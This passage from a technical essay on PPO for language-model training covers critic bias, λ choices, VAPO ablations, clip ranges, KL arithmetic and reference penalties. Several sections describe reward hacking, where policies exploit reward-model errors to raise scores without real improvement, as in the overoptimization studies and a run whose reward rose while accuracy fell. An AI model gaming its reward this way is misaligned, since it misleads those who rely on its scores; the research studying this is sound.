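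Their remedy for this bias was value pretraining. Before training the policy, they generated responses from a fixed model and trained the critic on the rewards that followed. Response length then no longer collapsed. But more pretraining wasn't always better. After the same 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150.

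The second problem they identify is that the final reward barely affects the critic's targets for early tokens. At λ = 0.95, the reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places before the end, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own later predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and keep it below 1 for the policy's advantages, where the lower value reduces noise. They argue that using two values adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation removes only the prediction before each token. The later predictions remain in the estimate, so the critic still has to be accurate.

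With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6 per cent on AIME, GRPO 35.8 and the corrected version, VC-PPO, 41.9. Without the separate λ values, VC-PPO scored 29.4 per cent, but this result may not test the critic's targets. It is the same as the score for a policy λ of 1, and two of the three other scores reported for both versions also match, so the ablation may have set both values to 1. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent on AIME and GRPO 38.9, but the two were nearly level on general science questions and programming.

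### Ablations in VAPO

The same company, ByteDance, published a fuller set of ablations a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined seven changes to PPO and removed them one at a time. The scores are average accuracy, in per cent, over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
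| VAPO without a λ adjusted to response length | 45 |
| VAPO with the upper clip bound at 1.2 instead of 1.28 | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| VAPO without extra training on correct responses | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three changes to the critic and the advantages mattered most. Leaving out value pretraining lowered the score by 49 points, while leaving out the wider clip range lowered it by 14. Standard PPO used ε = 0.2 and still ended up answering without any reasoning, so the clip gave little protection against bad advantages. The individual drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend on one another and no single figure measures how much one of them would help by itself.

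This time the test of separate λ values does concern the critic, because Yue and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward fading as it passes back to earlier tokens. For the policy, they set λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × response length), which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The reward therefore reaches further back in longer responses, but it still has a substantial direct effect only on roughly the last twentieth of the response. For earlier tokens, the advantage comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions, which helps to explain why an untrained critic did so much damage.

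### With and without a critic

GRPO and other methods without a critic became the usual choice for verifiable-reward training partly because of these difficulties. They use a group average in place of the critic, which saves the memory and computation of a second large network and has no starting bias to correct. They also have no value loss that could affect the policy by either route, though the group average can still be noisy.

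GRPO has no critic, so it assigns credit less precisely. A critic can give a wrong step in a correct solution a negative advantage, while GRPO gives every token in that solution the same positive one. Throughout that response, the clip therefore masks only tokens whose ratio rises above 1 + ε. GRPO also needs several answers to each prompt, and if they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. A critic still provides a signal in that case, because the reward can differ from its prediction.

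Yue and colleagues argue that a good critic raises the limit on what training can achieve. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method trained from the same base model. But VAPO also trains directly on correct responses, and without that addition it scored 54. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the remaining four-point gap is little more than one problem. Yue and colleagues also report that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which kept the critic but set λ to 1, did about as well as the critic-free methods. These results show that a critic can work on long reasoning, but they don't establish that it has a large advantage.

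Researchers are still looking for ways to make the critic reliable in preference RLHF. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model partway through PPO. Running PPO for longer before the retraining gave a better balance between reward and KL divergence, and the paper hypothesizes that this is because the critic is inaccurate early on. The method also resets the critic whenever the reward model changes.

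*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) instead trains a critic on the preference data before PPO begins and then freezes it. It argues that learning a reward model first and a critic afterwards is redundant, because PPO adds no new human judgments. Freezing the critic removes the instability of training two networks together. But the value of an unfinished response depends on the policy that will finish it, so a frozen critic is likely to become less accurate as the policy moves away from the models that generated the responses in the preference data.

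## RLHF experiments on the clip range, the learning rate and the number of steps

The learning rate and the number of gradient steps largely determine how far a policy moves in one iteration. The clip has an effect only if that movement pushes some probability ratios out of the range, and in several RLHF set-ups this rarely happened. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss and that PPO did at least as well without it. In other runs, training diverged at high learning rates even with clipping.

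### From learning rate to KL divergence

Let θ be the model's weights and Δθ the change that an update makes to them. In a given context, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is the average of log p(θ) − log p(θ + Δθ) over tokens drawn from the old policy. Expanding the second logarithm in powers of Δθ gives three terms:

1. The constant term cancels against log p(θ).
2. The first-order term contains the average of ∇log p. This average equals the sum of ∇p over the vocabulary, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.
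3. The second-order term is the first one that remains.

For small steps, therefore,

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F, the Fisher matrix, is the average of ∇log p × (∇log p)ᵀ. The product ΔθᵀFΔθ is the average squared change in a token's log probability, so the KL divergence is about half the average of (log r)².

If a model chooses between two tokens, each with a probability of 50 per cent, and its only weight is the log odds of the first, F is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

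| Change in the weight | First token's ratio | ½ΔθᵀFΔθ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.020 | 0.0199 |
| 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Doubling the learning rate doubles Δθ if the direction stays the same. The ratio then moves about twice as far from 1, but the KL divergence becomes four times as large.

Repeated steps compound in the same way. If each of eight steps alone would produce a KL divergence of 0.0001 and all eight point in the same direction, Δθ is eight times as long and the total KL divergence is 64 times as large, or 0.0064. If the directions are unrelated, the cross terms average out and the total is 0.0008, and if steps point in opposite directions, they cancel.

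### Adam, epochs and minibatches

Under plain gradient descent, the weight change Δθ is the learning rate times the gradient. Adam replaces each weight's gradient with a ratio, a running average of its gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the first training step this ratio is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Later, a weight still moves by about the learning rate if its gradient keeps the same sign and size. If its gradient is pure noise, the usual momentum of 0.9 reduces a typical step to a little under a quarter of the learning rate.

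The length of the step also depends on the number of weights. If N weights each move by the learning rate, the length of Δθ is the learning rate times √N. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a policy with 1.3 billion parameters and 7 × 10⁻⁶ for one with 6.7 billion, chosen after a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation from model size. At these rates, the two steps would have almost the same length, 0.54 and 0.57. The KL divergences may still have differed, because each model has its own Fisher matrix.

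Many implementations also use gradient-norm clipping, which caps the length of the gradient and is separate from PPO's clip. With Adam, if the cap halves every gradient, the running averages of the gradient and its square shrink to match, so the step stays the same. The cap matters when one gradient is much longer than the ones before it, because it keeps that gradient from dominating the averages for the next several steps.

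The number of epochs and the minibatch size determine how many steps PPO takes on each batch of responses. A second epoch doubles the number of steps. Its steps are also more likely to point in the same direction as those of the first, because they use the same responses, with the same accidental features. Smaller minibatches give more steps per epoch, but each step is noisier.

### One iteration with eight steps

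InstructGPT takes eight steps per iteration. The clip has no effect at the first step, because every ratio is still 1. At each later step, the ratios reflect the earlier updates in that iteration, all made on other responses, from one update at the second step to seven at the eighth.

Consider a token with positive advantage in the last minibatch, and suppose each step on the other responses raises its log probability by the same amount. Its gradient stops once the total passes ln 1.2, or 0.182. The table shows the steps at which the clip would mask such a token, depending on its minibatch:

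| Change in log probability per step | Ratio before step 8 | Steps at which the clip masks the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.07 | none |
| 0.03 | 1.23 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 1.52 | 5 to 8 |

Doubling the change in log probability per step from 0.03 to 0.06 raises the number of steps on which the clip is active from one to four. With two steps per iteration, the clip can act only if the first step changes the log probability by more than 0.182. With one step, it never acts, so ε = 0.01 and ε = 100 would give the same training run.

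The final step on a batch of responses never affects a ratio, because the model then writes new responses. The clip therefore does not limit that step, even if it is unusually large.

Gradient accumulation, which splits a batch to save memory, doesn't add steps. The software computes gradients on several small groups of responses and adds them up before it changes the weights, so all the ratios in those groups come from the same weights.

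### Published settings

The clip range varies little between published recipes. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. In 2026, the *PPO* documentation page for Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, still gave 0.2 as the default on both sides, though users can change the two thresholds separately.

Learning rates and sample reuse vary much more. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that replaces human raters with simulated ones, chose its settings for stable training on a tight compute budget. Zheng and colleagues used a much lower learning rate in their study of PPO's stability. The last column multiplies the learning rate by the number of steps, which gives roughly the furthest that Adam would move a weight in one iteration:

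| Run | Peak learning rate | Responses per iteration | Responses per step | Epochs | Steps | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 1.3B | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 | at most 512 | 4 | at least 4 | at least 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 6.7B | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 | at most 256 | 4 | at least 4 | at least 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| InstructGPT | 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ or more | 512 | 64 | 1 | 8 | at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
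| *AlpacaFarm* | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 | 256 | 2 | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 32 | at least 1 | at least 4 | at least 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Pythia | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 256 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Llama | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The earlier recipes allowed at least ten times as much movement per iteration as Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, and the one for the 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation model allowed at least thirty times as much. With the same direction and Fisher matrix, moving ten times as far multiplies the KL divergence by a hundred. These comparisons are rough because the models and tasks differ, but a clip range of 0.2 could easily take effect often in one recipe and rarely in another.

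### PPO without the clip in preference RLHF

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the destructive updates PPO guards against are mostly not a problem in RLHF. A robot's policy starts out nearly random, and its gradients are noisy enough to cause such updates, but a language model starts out extensively pretrained and fine-tuned. In their fine-tuned Llama model, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60 per cent of the probability on average, and the top 16 together had more than 90 per cent.

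This concentration also limits the ratios, since a token that starts with a probability of 60 per cent can't exceed a ratio of 1.67. Only less likely tokens have much room to exceed the clip range's upper limit.

"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested PPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, using Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion). For every combination of data and model, the clip affected less than 5 per cent of the loss per batch on average.

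They then removed the clip from a Llama run on the conversation data, along with the clip on the critic's loss. The reward curve didn't change meaningfully. Next they dropped the ratio and set λ to 1, which turns PPO into the plain policy gradient with a learned critic. They report that removing the clip gave, if anything, a slight boost.

Each batch got only two steps, and all ratios are 1 at the first, so if the 5 per cent figure is an average over both steps, it means 10 per cent at the second. The clip did remove some gradients, but this made no visible difference to the reward.

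The larger comparison in the same paper is less informative about the clip. GPT-4 judged each method's responses against reference responses, and the table gives the percentage of wins:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
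| RLOO with four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE and RLOO do not use a critic or clipping. REINFORCE is the original policy gradient method, and here it treats the whole response as one action. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

PPO came last in every column, but clipping probably doesn't explain the 20-point gap on Llama, because removing it barely changed the reward curve. The critic is a more likely cause. In a separate test of λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward fell steadily as λ decreased and the advantages relied more on the critic. PPO's responses in the Llama conversation runs also averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain policy gradient and 47.2 for REINFORCE. Yuan and colleagues traced similar shortening to a biased critic, but Ahmadian and colleagues don't test that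 explanation.

Their result on the clip applies to a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and two steps per batch. They chose that rate for PPO over 10⁻⁵, which would have allowed ten times as much movement. The experiment doesn't show whether the clip would have been unnecessary at the higher rate, or with the four epochs used in the summarisation runs.

The finding agrees with the robot experiments. Engstrom and colleagues could also drop the clip, but the best learning rates without it were much lower than for standard PPO. Low learning rates and little reuse of samples are already common in RLHF, so removing the clip requires no further adjustment.

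### What kept PPO stable

Zheng and colleagues looked for the parts of PPO that prevent a failure they call pattern collapse, in which the policy settles into a few ways of answering that the reward model scores highly and people don't like. They started from a fine-tuned Chinese version of Llama with 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts. They then changed one component at a time:

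| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different clip ranges for the policy | Little effect |
| Different caps on the gradient's length | Hardly any visible difference |
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Training curves much the same |
| Normalising and clipping the rewards | Stable for a time, but signs of collapse kept growing |
| Normalising and clipping the advantages | Similar, but harder to tune |
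| Entropy bonus | Stable only with a carefully chosen limit on the bonus |
| Penalty for departing from the reference model, β = 0.05 | Stable over longer training |
| Training the critic before the policy | More stable |
| Starting without supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

Changing the entropy bonus's limit by 10 per cent made training fail. The reference penalty worked without this sensitivity. A larger β kept the policy closer to the reference model but lowered the reward it reached.

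The clip range probably had so little effect because pattern collapse builds up over many iterations. Unlike the reference penalty, the clip doesn't respond to drift accumulated across iterations. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the policy may also stay well inside the clip range in every iteration.

Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic found no significant effect from the penalty at a weight of 0.001. Their own weight was fifty times larger, which could explain the disagreement. Their evidence is mainly training curves for one model size, and they stopped runs once they could compare the methods.

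They also compared the quantities that might warn of collapse. The reward kept rising and the training losses converged normally, even as human raters and GPT-4 found no matching improvement in the responses. Three other measurements did change noticeably:

- The KL divergence from the reference model rose.
- Responses became longer.
- Perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, so a low value means that the model was writing its favored patterns with great confidence.

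The distribution of rewards also developed a long tail. The average reward can hide this, because a minority of responses with abnormally high scores may account for much of its increase.

The final recipe, PPO-max, includes normalised and clipped rewards, the reference penalty, a pretrained critic, a cap on the gradient and a clipped value loss. Training with it was stable for 10,000 steps. On the English harmlessness prompts, human raters preferred its responses 62 per cent of the time and the original model's 5 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent. These comparisons tested the whole recipe, so they don't show whether each part helped.

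### Sweeps of the learning rate and the number of steps

OpenAI tested learning rates between 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ for the InstructGPT models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. Without further training on pretraining data alongside PPO, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. InstructGPT's recipe included the standard clip at ε = 0.2, so the clip evidently didn't prevent divergence at high learning rates. Adding the pretraining data made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate, presumably because its gradients pulled the weights back towards ordinary language modelling.

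InstructGPT's learning-rate limit doesn't carry over directly to other tasks. The 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation model trained successfully at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the rate at which InstructGPT runs of the same size began to diverge, and with four epochs instead of one. Its summaries were short, and its reference penalty was stronger (β = 0.05 instead of 0.02). Its learning rate fell linearly over the run, while InstructGPT's stayed constant after a warm-up.

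The InstructGPT team also varied the batch size, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with pretraining data mixed in. Human raters favored a batch size of 512 among five sizes from 64 to 1,024. The team then split that batch into minibatches of 64, 32, 16 or 8, which gave 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps per iteration. Taking 16 steps worked slightly better than 8, but taking more than 16 didn't help. The final models used 8 steps because minibatches of 64 made better use of the hardware.

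*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, found that several epochs per batch destabilised PPO, so it used one epoch, with 64 prompts per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Larger prompt batches made training faster but performance somewhat worse. More responses per prompt and more gradient accumulation recovered most of the lost performance. Both changes base each step on more responses, which also reduces gradient noise, so the result doesn't separate the effect of fewer steps from that of less noisy gradients.

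PPO software for language models often normalises advantages within each minibatch, and *AlpacaFarm* reports that this made training unstable when the minibatches were small. A few responses give a poor estimate of the average, so some advantages can get the wrong sign. Normalising over the whole batch avoided the problem.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, used verifiable rewards to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the Countdown Game, where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. With PPO, a learning rate above 10⁻⁶ raised accuracy faster and to a higher level, but accuracy fluctuated more. The policy's entropy also fell faster, so the model explored less as training went on. These results may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

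The most direct evidence on the clip range in preference RLHF comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that changing it had little effect. The clip range may matter more for long reasoning, since lowering the upper bound reduced accuracy in the VAPO ablations.

### Reading the training logs

When the clip fraction, the share of tokens that the clip masks, is close to zero, raising ε will hardly change the run. The fraction increases steeply with the size of an update. If the log ratios are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the KL divergence is about 0.00125 per token and only one ratio in 8,000 lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the KL divergence, but about 4.5 per cent of ratios then lie outside the range, more than 300 times as many. Real ratios include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so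 the increase is usually less abrupt.

It helps to log the clip fraction separately for each step, because an average over eight steps includes the first, where the fraction should be zero. If it isn't zero there, the software that generates the responses and the software that trains the model may be computing different probabilities, or the samples may be stale. The ratio in Thinking Machines' documentation uses the sampler's probabilities, so it would directly reflect any such mismatch.

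A rising clip fraction isn't a sign of progress. When Lian added an entropy bonus to PPO, both the clip fraction and the KL divergence increased, but accuracy was consistently lower than without the bonus.

The KL divergence from the sampling policy to the current one measures the overall size of the update in each iteration. If it is computed after the last step, it includes that step's change, which the clip cannot limit. If the KL is too large, halving the learning rate should cut it to about a quarter, provided the steps still point in similar directions. Comparisons between runs need the same units, since a KL of 0.001 per token is 0.3 over a response of 300 tokens.

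Software usually estimates this divergence from the sampled tokens alone. The simplest estimate, the average of −log r, is noisy and can be negative. Adding r − 1 to each token's value doesn't change the expected result, because the ratio r averages 1 under the sampling policy. The adjusted value, r − 1 − log r, is never negative. At a ratio of 1.1, the simple estimate is −0.095 and the adjusted one is 0.005. Lian describes the same formula for the divergence from the reference model. The two divergences need to be recorded separately, because a run can show all three of Zheng and colleagues' warning signs even if every update is small.

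The gradient norm is the length of the gradient before Adam rescales it, so it doesn't measure how far the weights move. Doubling every advantage doubles the norm but leaves Adam's step almost unchanged. The norm also depends on the implementation. For example, the loss in Thinking Machines' documentation is a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to give a larger norm than they would with an average. A sudden spike within one run is more informative than the norm's absolute level. It can come from a few tokens with negative advantages and very high ratios, as in the spikes that preceded collapse during INTELLECT-2's development. Those tokens may be too rare to show up in the clip fraction.

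## How far RLHF policies move from the starting model

A policy trained with PPO can stay within the clip range in every iteration and still end far from the starting model, because each iteration centers the range on the current sampling policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models using PPO without a reference penalty, and the KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A strong enough reference penalty can keep a model close to its starting point. Without one, a model that stays close does so mainly because training ends before it has moved far.

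### Small changes that add up

Suppose a token starts at a probability of one in a million and gains the full 20 per cent in every iteration. After n iterations its probability is 10⁻⁶ × 1.2ⁿ, which reaches 1 at

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.2) = 13.82 / 0.182 ≈ 76.

InstructGPT's run lasted about 500 iterations, more than six times as many as this takes. The table tracks the token, assuming that the probabilities of the other tokens stay in the same proportions to one another. Both KL columns show averages over the newer policy.

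| Iteration | Probability | KL from the sampling policy | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0095% | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 0.91% | 0.00014 | 0.074 |
| 75 | 87% | 0.061 | 11.6 |

No single iteration looks alarming on its own, even the last. The model almost never samples a token this rare, so the token's early gains in probability would have to come from training on other contexts, which changes the shared weights.

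If each of 100 iterations moves the model as a whole by a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the total divergence from the starting model is about 10 nats when all the moves point in the same direction, and about 0.1 nats when their directions are unrelated.

### What the reference penalty does differently

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty in the form that later RLHF work adopted:

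R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy and ρ is the reference model. Unlike the clip, this penalty grows as small changes accumulate. At β = 0.02, the penalty subtracts 0.27 points each time the model writes the token in the table at iteration 75.

The penalty can also pull the policy back toward the reference model, because it changes the reward and so can turn a positive advantage negative. The clip gives no corrective signal when it removes a token's gradient, as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. If a token improves the expected score by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the penalty on that token cancels the gain once the token is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model (a log ratio of 2). Beyond that, training makes the token less likely,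 ignoring penalties on other tokens.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model but sets no maximum distance. Ziegler and colleagues show that the policy with the highest penalised reward is proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β), where ρ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. If one response scores a point more than another, this optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds between them by e^(1/β). That is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that the policy was still significantly short of it after two million sampled continuations, though more training largely closed the gap.

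### Fixed and adaptive β

Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed for summarisation, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. For other tasks they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e),

where e is (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, e would be 0.5, so the limit applies and β rises by 2 per cent. At that rate it takes 35 updates to double.

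A fixed β keeps the weight of the KL penalty constant and lets the policy's distance from the starting model vary. The adaptive version adjusts β to keep that distance near a target, which makes runs easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for positive text. The continuations had 24 tokens, so 10 nats came to about 0.42 per token.

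More recent work also found that β and the result are only loosely linked. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a related algorithm at a range of penalty strengths. The reward didn't rise steadily with KL from the reference model. The paper attributes this to training noise, so one run per value of β is weak evidence of β's effect.

Moving further from the starting model is sometimes better. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models that had moved further, up to a threshold distance, kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. The paper chose β for safety training to keep the model helpful and its entropy roughly constant, since a smaller β typically lowers entropy.

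### In the reward or in the loss

A penalty in the loss stays active when the clip masks a token, unlike a penalty in the reward. The software also recalculates the loss penalty at every gradient step, but computes the reward penalty only once per iteration, from stored probabilities. A reward penalty on a later token also counts against the tokens that led to it.

The two placements can also push with different strengths. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a study of reward hacking (gaining reward without doing what the designers wanted), added this term to PPO's loss for each response:

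λ × ( log q + 1/q − 1 ),

where q is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and λ is the penalty's weight. The average of this term over the current policy's responses is λ times the usual KL divergence. Its derivative with respect to the log probability is λ × (1 − 1/q). The table compares this with the penalty that the same response would receive in the reward, leaving out the weights:

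| q | Penalty in the reward, log q | Downward push from the loss, 1 − 1/q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 |

When the KL penalty is in the loss, its push against a response that has become too likely levels off at 1, while its push to restore a neglected response can be very large. The constant 1 contributes nothing to the gradient when averaged over responses from the current policy. The remaining term is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the current policy. The penalty in the loss therefore mainly keeps the policy from losing responses that the reference model would have given, and the same β can have different effects in the two placements.

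### Distances measured from 2019 to 2022

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone. Without the KL penalty, a model trained on a known sentiment reward wrote strings of repeated words. With a KL target of 10 nats, the text stayed readable, and 88 per cent of the time people preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to those from the original model.

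A bug showed the limits of this protection. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training rewarded the opposite of what people wanted while still favoring natural language. The model's text was fluent but always sexually explicit, because the labelers had been told to rate explicit text very low.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the KL. They explain this with an approximation for small changes in the policy. The KL grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change because the starting model isn't already optimal.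 They infer that most of RLHF training stays in the region where this approximation holds.

"Small" here refers to the approximation, and the probability of a whole response can still change enormously. At a KL of 25 nats, a typical response from the trained model is about 72 billion times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the response is 128 tokens long, the maximum in most of these runs, each token is only about 22 per cent more likely on average.

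Bai and colleagues also tested whether the higher reward reflected real improvement. They split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the policy. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the model not used for training gave lower scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward model it was trained on.

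### True reward against distance

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in detail, using a synthetic set-up to avoid the cost of human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters, and its score counted as the true, or "gold", reward. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, the curve for PPO was

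gold reward = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears completely at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. If the gold reward peaked at 20 nats, it would be back at its starting level at about 148.

In most of these runs β was zero. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold reward still depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, which had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

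KL doesn't measure how much a policy has optimised its reward consistently across methods. Picking the best of n responses from the starting model gives a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for 64 responses and 10 nats for 60,000. PPO reached a much higher KL than this for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with only a small increase in KL.

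*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that extremely large errors aren't rare enough to ignore. Suppose the starting model produces a certain worthless response with a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. Raising that probability to 1 per cent adds 10 points to the average reward and raises the KL by only about 0.15 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.015 points, so training would favor the change.

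The decline with distance also occurs in methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted those methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

### Dropping or resetting the penalty

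Many recipes for verifiable-reward training leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the starting model, but that the penalty is unnecessary when a model learns long chains of reasoning, because it can then move a long way. DAPO also checks answers with a program, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

This argument covers only what the program checks. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning is readable, and nothing in the reward preserves the model's other skills. Even the checked score can be misleading. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

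*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the KL penalty in long training runs on reasoning tasks. It found that a penalty in the loss maintained entropy better than DAPO's techniques and made training more stable. But as the policy moved away from the reference model, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The paper therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser. The penalty then has the same weakness as the clip, because its reference point also moves with the policy, although much less often.

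Resetting the reference model has also worked in preference RLHF. If training reaches the ideal policy each time, two rounds with a reset between them give ρ × e^(r/β) × e^(r/β), the same as one round with half the penalty. In practice, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the same reference model beat a fixed β, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved accurate. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, resetting less often gave more gold reward for a given KL. The path a policy takes may therefore matter as well as how far it moves, which Gao and colleagues' experiments with a fixed reference model didn't show.

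Maximising the KL-penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to an ideal policy, which is the reference model reweighted by reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses objectives of this type in a simplified model with one old and one new kind of behaviour, and shows that the optimal policy keeps a share of the old kind if the target does. As the penalty coefficient β approaches zero, however, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so the reference model's other behaviour is no longer preserved.

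*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks. It measured drift on each earlier task by comparing later models with the one saved at the end of that task. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips one ratio per response, the average KL on earlier tasks was much higher than with a method that penalised changes to selected weights, and the gap widened in later stages. For the smaller model, the average final score was 55.9 with GSPO and 67.3 with the weight penalty. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2, so the choice of weights mattered.

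### What keeps a run near its start

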